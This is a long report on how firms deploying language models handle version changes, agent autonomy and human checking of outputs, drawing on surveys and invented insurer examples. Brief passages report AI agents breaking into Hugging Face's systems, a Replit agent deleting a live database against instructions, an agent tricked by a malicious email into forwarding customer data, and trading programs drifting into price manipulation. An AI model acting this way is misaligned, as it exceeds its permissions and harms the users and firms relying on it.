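Businesses that connect their own software to a model have more protection, because they can often stay on a particular version, which is called pinning. The provider offers dated versions of the model and usually also a general name that always points to the newest one. An insurer that uses the general name gets improvements automatically, along with any new faults, whereas pinning a version would keep the behaviour it has tested.

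Pinning a version only works until the provider retires it. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The insurer may therefore have only 60 days to test a replacement and, if necessary, rewrite its instructions. Newer models are usually better overall, but some changes could help one deployer and hurt another, such as Mythos 5.1's tendency to give both more right and more wrong answers from memory.

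All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a log of changes, but Wan and colleagues report that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose their rules for numbering and retiring versions. The researchers warn that without this information, customers may struggle to understand what has changed or to make sure they are using the right version. Providers can also log only the changes they know about, so OpenAI could hardly have used its log to warn customers about sycophancy it had not noticed.

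Financial firms have raised the same problem with their regulators. The Bank of England and the FCA convene an AI Consortium, whose members come from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that a group of members was studying how firms can have "limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules", which makes it harder for them to assess risks and stay in control. Members also discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

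The minutes record the views of members, not of the Bank, and do not name the speakers. They contain no count of firms that have had an update go wrong. But the membership includes suppliers such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as well as their customers, so the discussion was not limited to dissatisfied buyers.

### Models inside other products

A firm can pin a version only if it knows which model it is using, and it may not know about a model built into another product. The invented insurer's help-desk software might gain a button that summarises a customer's messages. The vendor may later switch to a cheaper model without changing the button. Staff who don't know that a language model writes the summaries will have no reason to check them for made-up details.

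The insurer would find it hard to work this out from what the provider discloses. Companies averaged only 29% in the transparency index's category for a model's impact, which covers the products and kinds of customers that use the model. A vendor can tell its customers which model it uses, but a small customer may not know to ask, and the vendor may regard the answer as a trade secret.

Surveys of firms can't count these hidden models directly, but the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June give some evidence of how much firms rely on vendors. Consortium members surveyed their own professional network and found that firms relied more on software as a service, which a vendor runs on its own computers and customers reach over the internet, than on models they host themselves. A vendor can change this kind of software for every customer at once. The survey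 is weak evidence of how common software as a service is, because members' contacts may not represent the industry and the minutes give no figures. It also doesn't measure how many of those firms knew which model they were using.

Even a firm that knows all its models may not know how they behave together. The Consortium's members noted in June that most uses of generative AI involve several connected models and components, and that models can be updated independently. An insurer's assistant might have one model that sorts incoming claims, a search tool that finds the relevant policy and a second model that drafts the letter. If an update to the search tool makes it return last year's policy, the letters will give the wrong excess, even though the model that writes them has not changed. The members therefore wanted firms to test both the whole system and its parts.

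Other errors are hard for any single firm to detect. The members warned that the same error could spread gradually through many firms and go unnoticed until somebody compared the firms. If ten insurers use the same claims product and it slightly misreads one common clause, each insurer might receive two or three complaints and treat them as isolated mistakes. The vendor might notice the pattern if the insurers passed the complaints on. One group of members suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs so that others could learn from them.

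One Consortium member also suggested separate playbooks for developers and deployers on explaining how AI systems behave, since the two may face different challenges. The suggestion makes sense, because a deployer that bought its model as part of a help-desk product may first have to find out which model it has. It is not a recommendation from the Consortium, which plans to publish its final work later in 2026.

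## How does what deployers know affect adoption?

A firm that knows little about how a model behaves might delay using it, or might go ahead because it has seen nothing to worry about. A firm that has found the model's weak points in testing can use it for some tasks and not others. Surveys offer some evidence of all three responses, but most record opinions at a single point in time, so they can show whether poor understanding and slow adoption occur together, but not whether one causes the other.

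### Does poor understanding slow firms down?

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations from December 2025 to January 2026 for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents on a large scale. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps, using other software, with little human input. Far fewer respondents named regulatory uncertainty or technical limitations.

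An organisation can worry about an agent's security even when it understands the agent well. One bank's security team might block an agent because nobody can tell what it would do with access to the payments system. Another team might block the same agent because tests showed that a malicious email could trick it into forwarding customers' data. Both teams could give McKinsey the same answer, although the second knows the agent well.

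Nearly 60% of respondents said that gaps in knowledge and training were the main barrier to responsible AI practices, such as managing risks and making somebody accountable for them. They were describing barriers to managing AI well, not to using it. A firm where nobody knows how to test a model might wait until it has hired someone who does, or it might deploy the model untested.

The share was about 50% a year earlier. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes that earlier sample as more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, so some of the increase may come from a change in who answered. The 2026 respondents all had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Firms that had rejected AI because they didn't understand it would be less likely to employ such people, so the survey probably misses many such firms.

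The Bank of England's meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 give a better idea of how a lack of knowledge can delay adoption. Many financial firms have a "second line", a group of risk specialists who check the risks that other departments take. According to the Bank's summary, these specialists remain cautious about AI, which "may delay AI deployment pipelines". Possible reasons were a shortage of people with AI skills and a wish to prove to supervisors that the firm had met all their expectations.

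A shortage of experts can delay a project even if the firm's experts understand the model well. If a bank has four people who can validate a language model, and each validation takes one of them a month, the bank can validate 48 uses a year. If its departments propose 60, 12 will have to wait.

Participants disagreed about whether the second line was too cautious. The Bank published no count of delayed projects, and people who want to launch AI products may be quick to blame the colleagues who check them. Participants also named causes of delay that have little to do with understanding models, such as data protection assessments and differences between countries' rules. Contract negotiations were slow too, because some AI providers were unfamiliar with the rules regulated firms must follow.

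In their 2026 survey, the Bank and the FCA also asked firms about barriers to adoption. According to Legal 500, prominent constraints included information security, operational resilience (keeping services running when something fails) and limited transparency. Limited transparency is the closest of these to poor understanding. Lewis Silkin reports that firms found existing data protection and privacy law the most burdensome regulation.

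Other surveys suggest that problems with their own data hold many firms back. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026) reports that 41% of the more than 1,000 senior executives at US financial firms surveyed by the accountancy firm PwC said fragmented or poor-quality data was the biggest barrier to expanding AI across their workforce. For example, an insurer that keeps its policies in three incompatible databases may know exactly what a model can do but still be unable to give it the right policy.

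The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* describes a March 2026 survey of 150 people who lead innovation at UK banks. Of these, 77% said old systems that restrict access to data significantly limited their ability to adopt AI. SaaScada carried out the survey and sells software that replaces such systems, so it has an interest in this result.

The same survey also gives some evidence that poor understanding doesn't stop adoption. While 31% of respondents said that their bank was using AI in core operations or decisions, only 12% were very confident that it could explain AI-driven decisions to regulators. At most 12% of respondents could be in both groups, so at least 19% said their bank used AI in this way but weren't very confident that it could explain the decisions.

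Distrust doesn't seem to stop firms from using AI agents either. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, conducted for the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted agents. So at least a fifth of respondents did not say they trusted agents but worked at organisations that used them in decisions.

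In the British financial survey, too, more than half of the systems with a large impact came from third parties, although most firms did not rely on a deep understanding of them. Poor understanding probably delays some projects, particularly where a risk team has to approve them, but many firms adopt systems they don't understand well.

McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report large benefits from AI, including a contribution of more than 5% to operating profit. McKinsey, which sells advice on the subject, concluded that the spending enables firms to get value from AI. If so, firms that test and control their models gain more from them. But the finding is a correlation. Only large companies can spend $25 million on this, and they may get more from AI for other reasons, such as better data.

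### Limiting what agents can do

If a deployer knows where a model fails, it can often avoid most of the errors while giving up only part of the benefit. Suppose that Southern Mutual, the invented insurer that tested 500 letters, finds that the model makes a material error in 1% of letters about simple claims and 11% of letters about complicated ones. It sends 8,000 simple and 2,000 complicated letters a month:

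8,000 × 1% + 2,000 × 11% = 80 + 220 = 300 errors

If the insurer's staff write the complicated letters themselves, the model writes a fifth fewer letters, but its errors fall by nearly three quarters, from 300 to 80. An insurer that knew only the overall error rate of 3% could not make this choice. It would have to accept all 300 errors, check the letters or stop using the model.

British financial firms appear to limit their agents in a similar way. Of the 105 firms that answered the full 2026 survey, 80% (about 84) had deployed agents, and Lewis Silkin reports that a further 14% planned to within a year. Most of the agents recommended actions, while people made the decisions and carried them out. Only 2% of firms (about two) had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

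Firms in the survey were willing to use agents for internal productivity, coding and communicating with customers, but were much more reluctant to let them approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments. Fewer than 10% expected agents to do these things, even counting planned deployments. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself.

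凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs traded with each other. Without communicating, the programs could gradually end up manipulating prices just by responding to each other's trades. A bank that tested only its own program would not see this, so a sensible bank might keep people in charge of trades even after good test results.

We would expect this pattern if knowing about failures leads firms to narrow their use of AI without stopping it. But the published figures don't show why firms set these limits. Some may have tested their agents and found faults, while others may have been cautious because they hadn't tested them. Firms may also limit agents because supervisors expect somebody at the firm to answer for its decisions, and because a wrong payment is harder to reverse than a bad summary. Agents are also new, and firms tend to start with easier jobs, so these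 firms may give them more authority in a few years.

Other figures on autonomy are much higher. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. So about 58% of all the firms had given agents autonomy, compared with 2% in the British survey.

Much of the gap probably comes from the word "broad". An agent that sorts emails without asking anyone has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad. The two surveys also covered different firms. A better question would ask whether an agent can take a particular action, such as issuing a £200 refund without approval, so that firms giving the same answer would mean the same thing.

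Participants in the Bank's meetings also thought that agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop to limit what they do. A claims handler can approve a letter before it goes out. But if an agent looks up a policy, contacts a garage, compares quotes and updates a file, stopping for approval at every step would remove much of the benefit, while approval only at the end might come after a mistake has had an effect.

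### Are people who know less about AI keener to use it?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly show that people with lower AI literacy, meaning less factual knowledge about AI, want to use it more. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose those with higher AI literacy.

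In a study of 27 countries, researchers measured AI literacy using indicators such as AI job titles, online programming activity and coursework. They measured receptivity by how many people agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. On average, agreement was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the literacy score of another. Adjusting for income, education and life expectancy with a UN index reduced the difference to about 4 points. The literacy score reflects how many AI specialists a country has more than what an ordinary resident knows, so the study is fairly weak evidence about individuals.

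Another study tested 234 students with 25 questions about AI and asked how they would use a chatbot for written assignments. They answered on a scale from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Ten more correct answers on the test predicted a rating about half a point lower on this scale. The study concerns writing, so it is closer to how most firms use language models.

Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI find it more magical, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. People with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI even though they also rated it as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. In the last study, the researchers varied whether the tasks seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as feeling emotions or having a sense of humour. People with lower literacy were more willing than those with higher literacy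 to give AI the tasks that seemed to need these qualities, but less willing to give it the others.

The researchers varied the tasks but only measured how much people knew about AI, so the link between literacy and receptivity is a correlation in all seven studies. Teaching people about AI would not necessarily make them less receptive to it.

The link may also be weak for language models. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study that asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues had averaged the answers. He separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds, which included image generators and health apps. His model gave these chances that a person had never used a tool in that time:

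| | Very low AI literacy | Very high AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| Other AI tools | 50% | 82% |

"Very low" and "very high" mean two standard deviations below and above the average. The difference for writing assistants could be due to chance. When he used the original study's control variables, the link between literacy and how often people used writing assistants became statistically significant, so he doesn't conclude that the link is zero. His criticism doesn't affect the study of students, which covered only a chatbot. However, that study measured what students said they would do rather than what they had done.

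Even a strong link among individuals might not hold for firms. A person can start using a chatbot because it seems magical, but a bank usually needs approval from its technology, legal and risk staff. An enthusiastic manager who knows little about AI may therefore have to persuade a sceptical expert. Firms also often want AI for jobs that don't obviously need human emotions, such as comparing a claim with a policy. For jobs like these, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

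Among firms, knowledge and adoption may even rise together, because larger banks can afford more AI specialists and also have more uses for AI. Using AI also teaches staff about it. The finding about individuals may apply better to an employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot without asking anyone, or to a small business whose owner decides alone.

In a larger firm, ignorance seems more likely to speed up adoption because the firm skips tests than because anyone is in awe of the technology. Northern Mutual, the invented insurer that found no errors in 20 letters, could launch its system while Southern Mutual was still deciding how to handle complicated claims. Northern might look like the better-run company until it started receiving complaints.

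Competition could encourage organisations to adopt AI without knowing how well it works. In PwC's survey, 77% of executives said that their organisation was not keeping pace with AI innovation, and the same share said that most of their AI investments were not producing measurable returns. Many therefore wanted to move faster without being able to show that their existing investments were worthwhile. These findings concern the value of AI rather than its errors, but a firm that measures neither has little reason to slow down.

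### Did the agent incidents of 2026 change firms' plans?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More incidents involving providers' agents became public over the next two months. If knowing about failures makes deployers more cautious, they might have delayed deploying their own agents or limited them further.

The main surveys from 2026 don't show whether they did. The Bank and the FCA published their results in October, but neither Legal 500 nor Lewis Silkin reports any question about the incidents. McKinsey finished its survey in January. SAS's survey came out on 2 September, but it covered 28 countries, so many of the answers may well have come before the attack. Semafor writes that executives' confidence "falls as the technology gains autonomy", but this compares trust in agents with trust in generative AI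 generally, not trust before and after the summer.

On 13 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told a parliamentary committee that applications to the FCA's AI Lab and its testing programme had risen by about 50% in a year, according to Legal 500. The applications included several trials of agents that make payments. Firms had not lost interest in agents over the year as a whole, although much of the rise could have come before July. Firms that apply to test agents with their regulator may also be more careful than most.

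Worry about AI can lead firms to buy more of it. In the British survey, 80% of respondents thought that the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI would have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Many expected to respond by deploying AI security tools, according to Lewis Silkin. A bank that took the Hugging Face attack seriously might therefore postpone an agent that makes payments but buy one that looks for weaknesses in the bank's own systems. If a survey's only question was whether the bank used agents, the bank's answer would not change.

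## How often are outputs checked before they are used?

Firms that keep people in charge of payments still let language models do a lot of ordinary writing. A claims manager with hundreds of drafts a day must decide how many someone will read before they are sent. Most of the evidence on how often outputs are checked comes from asking organisations and workers what they do.

### What organisations report

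McKinsey's *The state of AI* (March 2025) reports on a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees review everything it creates before it is used. A similar share said that employees check 20% or less. People in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees review everything, perhaps because a named professional has to answer for the work.

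These answers are more than two years old, and firms have since given AI different jobs. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that by mid-2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. A question about reviewing content before use may not capture actions that agents take, such as changing a customer's record.

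The 2024 answers still allow a rough calculation of coverage. Suppose that 27% of organisations checked everything, 27% checked between none and 20%, and the other 46% checked something in between. This leaves out anyone who answered "don't know". The average share that an organisation checked must then lie between these limits:

lowest = 0.27 × 100% + 0.27 × 0% + 0.46 × 20% ≈ 36%

highest = 0.27 × 100% + 0.27 × 20% + 0.46 × 100% ≈ 78%

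If organisations were spread evenly within each group, the average would be about 57%, but they may not have been.

The share of all outputs that are checked could be much lower, because this average gives a small firm the same weight as a large one. For example, nine small firms might each send 100 AI-drafted letters a month and check them all, while one large firm sends 10,000 and checks a tenth. The average firm would check 91% of its letters, but together the firms would check only 1,900 of 10,900, or 17%.

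Many respondents were probably also guessing. Fewer than one in five said their organisation tracked performance measures for its generative AI, and a firm that doesn't track how well a tool works is unlikely to have counted how many of the tool's outputs its staff read.

Some of the 27% who said "all" may also have overlooked part of what their organisation does. One of McKinsey's examples of a review was an employee checking a chatbot's response before the customer sees it. Few firms can run a chatbot this way, because the customer would have to wait and the employee could just as well write the answer. The Travelers telephone assistant couldn't work this way. Respondents who said "all" probably worked somewhere without a customer chatbot, or were thinking only of documents.

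### Having a rule about checking

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 65% of the 109 "high performers" said their organisation had defined processes for determining how and when a person needs to validate a model's output, compared with 23% of the 1,643 other respondents. High performers were people who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and called its value significant. Combining the two groups, roughly 26% of respondents reported having such a process.

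The item's wording changed slightly in 2026, to whether the organisation had determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop", with validation for accuracy as an example. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 high performers with 1,429 others and again described human review as one of the practices that distinguished high performers.

An organisation can have such a rule and check very little. The invented insurer might require a claims handler to approve every letter that refuses cover. If 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly letters refuse cover, handlers who always follow the rule still check only 15% of the letters. A firm that had decided none of its outputs needed a human in the loop could also truthfully answer yes to the 2026 item. Another insurer might have no rule but employ cautious handlers who read every letter.

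Wilkinson (2026), writing for customer service managers in *McKinsey's State Of AI*, takes the gap between 65% and 23% as a sign that human validation is changing from a safety net into a normal way of running a business. The gap is much too wide to be chance, even with only 109 high performers. But the same person told McKinsey both that AI was benefiting the organisation and that its processes were good, and someone proud of an AI programme may overstate both.

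Like McKinsey's finding about spending on responsible AI, the gap is only a correlation. Some organisations may have written their rules because of bad experiences with AI. According to Wilkinson, 30% of respondents to the 2025 survey said their organisation had suffered a negative consequence because AI was inaccurate.

### What workers report

Workers see more of the outputs than executives do. The largest of these studies is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG. It began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Over 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

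The 66% figure for people who rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy comes from the study reported in The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The study also found that 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. If both percentages describe the same group of respondents, at least 22% did both.

The 66% figure doesn't measure how often people skip checking, so it may include someone who usually checks but once used a paragraph without reading it. It also covers AI in general, although Ryser and colleagues cite it as a finding about language models.

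Resume Now, a company that sells an online tool for writing résumés, asked 1,012 employed American adults in December 2025 how often they review AI output, and 40% said every time. It ran the survey on Pollfish, an online polling platform. Connext Global used the same platform a month later to survey 1,000 American adults who use AI in their daily work, as HR Dive reports. The table shows the worker surveys alongside Ryser and colleagues' study of users in general.

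| Sponsor or researchers | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 48,000 people, including 32,000 workers, in 47 countries, from November 2024 | Relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy | 66% |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, December 2024 to January 2025 | Always verifying | 38% |
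| | | Verifying selectively | 51% |
| | | Never verifying | 11% |
| Resume Now | 1,012 employed US adults, December 2025 | Reviewing every time | 40% |
| | | Reviewing most of the time | 25% |
| | | Reviewing only when something seems off | 17% |
| | | Usually trusting the output as it is | 18% |
| Connext | 1,000 US adults who use AI at work, January 2026 | AI is reliable at work without human oversight | 17% |
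| | | AI needs attention almost every time | 28% |
| | | AI needs attention sometimes | 54% |

It is unclear which respondents Resume Now's percentages cover. In the same survey, 42% of respondents said they had not used AI tools for work, and another 17% said they had not yet but planned to, which leaves about 40% who had. But the answers about reviewing add up to 100%, and the company publishes them as shares of "workers". If everyone answered, most respondents were describing how they would treat AI output at work, or how they treat it at home. In principle, everyone who said "every time" could have never used AI in their job.

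Connext avoided this problem by surveying only people who use AI at work, but it asked for their opinion of AI rather than what they do with each output. Someone can believe that AI needs attention almost every time and still be too busy to check it. The answers do give some evidence of behaviour, since only 4% said they rarely have to do follow-up work after using AI. The most common kinds of follow-up were editing or fixing the output (42%) and reviewing or approving it (34%).

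Connext also found that 37% thought AI was right without fixes most of the time. That figure depends partly on how carefully people check, because an output nobody examines will seem to need no fixes. Measures of correction have the same limit, since people can only redo work they have found to be bad. For example, HR Dive mentions a report by the software company Workday in which almost 40% of apparent productivity gains were lost to rework and poor output.

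### How people choose what to check

The survey by Ryser and colleagues is small, but most of its questions were open-ended, so participants could explain themselves. A quarter of them said they decided whether to verify an answer based on what would happen if it were wrong. They were more likely to check work for a university course or an employer, and often didn't check simple facts or matters of little personal importance.

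One participant said they checked an answer if it mattered, if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. Others checked mainly when an answer looked strange. Very few of those who didn't check said why. One had thought ChatGPT was "reputable", and another assumed its information came from valid Google sources.

Checking the most important outputs first makes sense for a deployer with limited staff. Although it cannot replace a random sample, checking the outputs that look odd also has some value. Suppose the invented insurer's staff check only the 1,000 letters that look odd, and these include 90 of the 300 bad letters. If the staff spot 80% of the bad letters they check, they catch 72. A random tenth of the letters would contain about 30 bad ones, and the staff would catch about 24 of them at the same rate.

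But the other 210 bad letters look fine and go out unread. The 72 errors also give the staff a misleading idea of the error rate, because they are 7.2% of the letters read and 0.7% of all the letters, while the true rate is 3%. Their method works best for clumsy errors, but most of the errors language models produce are fluent.

In Ryser and colleagues' study, 49% of participants said that hallucinations (statements a model makes up) had not changed their trust in the model, 20% said their trust had fallen a little, and 31% said it had fallen significantly. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

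### Why the surveys disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare only the people who say they always check. They made up 38% of Ryser and colleagues' participants and 40% of Resume Now's, while 27% of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisation reviews everything. If the Melbourne figure includes anyone who has ever relied on an output without evaluating it, the remaining 34% always evaluate what they rely on. Melbourne's finding that two-thirds don't check and Resume Now's finding that 40% check every time could therefore describe nearly the same behaviour.

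Words such as "regularly" make survey results harder to compare. In the EY index that Ryser and colleagues cite, only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content. The index's global figure is for people who verify regularly, and the German figure probably is too. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, where 65% of participants lived in Germany, 89% of all participants verified outputs always or selectively. Both results could be right if many users in Germany check occasionally but not regularly.

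The participants also differed. Ryser and colleagues recruited theirs through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter were students. Students have good reasons to check what they hand in, and people who volunteer for a survey about ChatGPT's mistakes may think about those mistakes more than most. The researchers consider their results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, which seems too confident for a sample recruited this way.

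Surveys of organisations mostly reach senior people. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 72% of the about 1,490 respondents who used AI in their own jobs were senior managers or executives, and only 13% were individual contributors (staff who don't manage anyone). An executive is likely to know that the firm requires staff to check AI-drafted letters, but much less likely to know whether they do it when they are busy.

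Executives also can't report on AI use that staff hide from them. In Resume Now's survey, 15% of respondents said they had used AI tools for work without telling their manager.

The amount of checking needed also depends on the kind of output. In McKinsey's 2024 survey, 63% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said it produced text, more than a third said images and more than a quarter said computer code. A person can judge a marketing image at a glance, but has to look up the policy to check a letter about an insurance excess. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants used a language model only to shorten and rearrange their own writing, and discarded anything they didn't like. Someone who uses AI to suggest names for a newsletter has nothing to verify, and might answer "never" without taking any risk.

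People may also exaggerate how much they check, because survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look responsible (social desirability bias). Ryser and colleagues found signs that some answers were exaggerated. Some participants said they always verified outputs but also admitted relying uncritically on summaries. To check a summary properly, they would have had to read the original, which the summary was meant to spare them.

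This bias probably affects managers more than workers, because a manager who says that nobody reviews the outputs is admitting to a management failure, while anonymous workers have less to lose. But an employee who knows they are expected to check every time may still answer "every time" when they remember only the last important document they checked.

Finally, many sponsors benefit from a worrying result or from the attention it gets. KPMG and McKinsey sell advice on managing AI, and Workday sells business software. Resume Now can get its name into the press with a striking figure about work. Its headline finding, that 35% of workers "rarely or only occasionally review" AI output, combines the 17% who review only when something seems off with the 18% who usually trust the output. The company could instead have reported from the same data that 65% review AI output every time or most of the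 time.

Sponsored figures can still be accurate. The academic study by Ryser and colleagues, who had no obvious commercial interest, found nearly the same share of people who always check. The bigger danger is in how sponsors choose questions and headlines, so the full set of answers is safer to use than the number in the press release.

### What range is believable?

A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and two-fifths of respondents say that they, or their organisations, check every output. Roughly a tenth to a fifth of users say they never check the output or usually trust it. Most of the others check only some outputs, which fits the reasons that Ryser and colleagues' participants gave.

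The share of outputs that people check is less certain. McKinsey's 2024 answers allow an average of 36% to 78% per organisation. Resume Now's answers give another rough estimate if "most of the time" means more than half, and if the people who review only odd-looking outputs or usually trust them check less than half:

lowest = 0.40 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% ≈ 53%

highest = 0.40 × 100% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.35 × 50% ≈ 83%

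These limits are for an average person rather than an average organisation, and they depend on people who may never have used AI at work. The two ranges overlap between 53% and 78%, but the overlap is not necessarily a good estimate, because exaggeration would push both ranges up. Coverage of about half would be consistent with both sets of answers if Resume Now's were slightly exaggerated, but so would many other figures. If the heaviest users of AI check the smallest share of its output, as in the example of the large firm that checks a tenth of its letters, coverage across all outputs could be far below half.

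Records of what people do could show more precisely how often they check outputs. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs and data from the systems people use. In an insurer's claims software, for example, a log might record when a draft appeared, whether the handler opened the policy, what the handler changed and when the letter went out. If a handler approved 200 two-page letters in 20 minutes, or one every six seconds, that would not count as a review, even if the handler reported checking them in a survey.

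Logs give better evidence that a check didn't happen than that it did. If a letter stays on the screen for five minutes, the handler may have read it carefully or may have been away from the desk. A handler who knows the policy by heart can also check the excess without opening the file, and the log won't record that check. The insurer could solve part of the problem by asking handlers to record the excess from the policy before the software shows them the draft. The software could then compare that figure with the one in the draft, and the log would contain evidence of a specific check instead of a click on "approve".

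## How does checking differ between software, law, medicine and government?

A claims handler can check the excess stated in a letter against the insurer's policy record. In other kinds of work, people might compare an output with tests, a court record, or a conversation that nobody recorded. Professions also differ in who checks outputs and what happens to those who skip the check.

### Software

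Programmers can run code, so a computer can do part of the checking. They write automated tests, which feed the code a known input and compare the result with the right answer. A test of an insurer's payment system might enter a £1,000 repair with a £250 excess and confirm that the system pays £750. In many firms a colleague also reads each change before it joins the main version of the program (code review). But tests catch only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. If nobody wrote a test for a customer with two policies, code that pays such a customer twice for the same claim would pass the tests.

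Stack Overflow (2026), a website where programmers answer each other's questions, asked 14,304 people how much they trusted the output of AI tools in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
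| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow combines the first four answers and reports that 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But in 2025 it asked whether people trusted the output to be accurate. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87% and could easily have answered "no" in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives the 2025 figure as 33%, down from 43% a year earlier. The new answers don't show whether that decline has reversed.

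For many programmers, trust in AI depends on being able to check its output, and the way they use it fits this. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, and 61% used it to find bugs. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake can reach customers before anyone reviews it.

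Libnanews' *Developers* reports that Stack Overflow recruited survey respondents through its own site, blog and mailing list between June and August. Our World in Data warns that frequent users of the site were more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent all developers.

Sonar, which sells software that scans code for faults, asked about checking more directly in an October 2025 survey of over 1,100 developers. According to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, many of them came from its own user community. Of those surveyed, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history). So at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it.

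A programmer may skip the check because tests and a colleague's review come later, so half of all AI-generated code doesn't necessarily go live unchecked. Programmers who say they "always check" may only run the code once to see whether it crashes. Sonar also reports that users of its product were 44% less likely than others to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code. Firms that buy a checking tool are probably more careful in other ways too, which may explain part of the difference.

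Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. In Sonar's survey, 38% said that AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report, and IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that 58% needed to spend more time reviewing code or other output from AI. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years, so the newest developers may be the least likely to look for faults.

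Large firms have so much AI-generated code that the amount of review matters a great deal. Libnanews cites an August 2026 note in which Uber attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to agents. Uber still planned for engineers to approve some of this work, but the 70% figure doesn't show how closely anyone read the changes. The repository where a firm stores its code usually records who approved each change and when, so the firm could count the changes that nobody approved.

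Review before release also does not cover an agent that acts directly on a live system. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases programmers experiment on from the ones customers use.

### Law

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and anyone can look up whether a decision exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from Free Law Project for doing this. But AI's mistakes in legal work range from invented cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. Somebody has to read a real case to find out whether it supports an argument, and no database can show whether the argument was wise.

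The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they claimed were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them partly for defending the cases instead of correcting the mistake.

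The lawyers had failed to check ChatGPT's answers against anything independent of ChatGPT. Even the independent sources briefly became less reliable after Castel attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, initially took in the invented decision's full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days.

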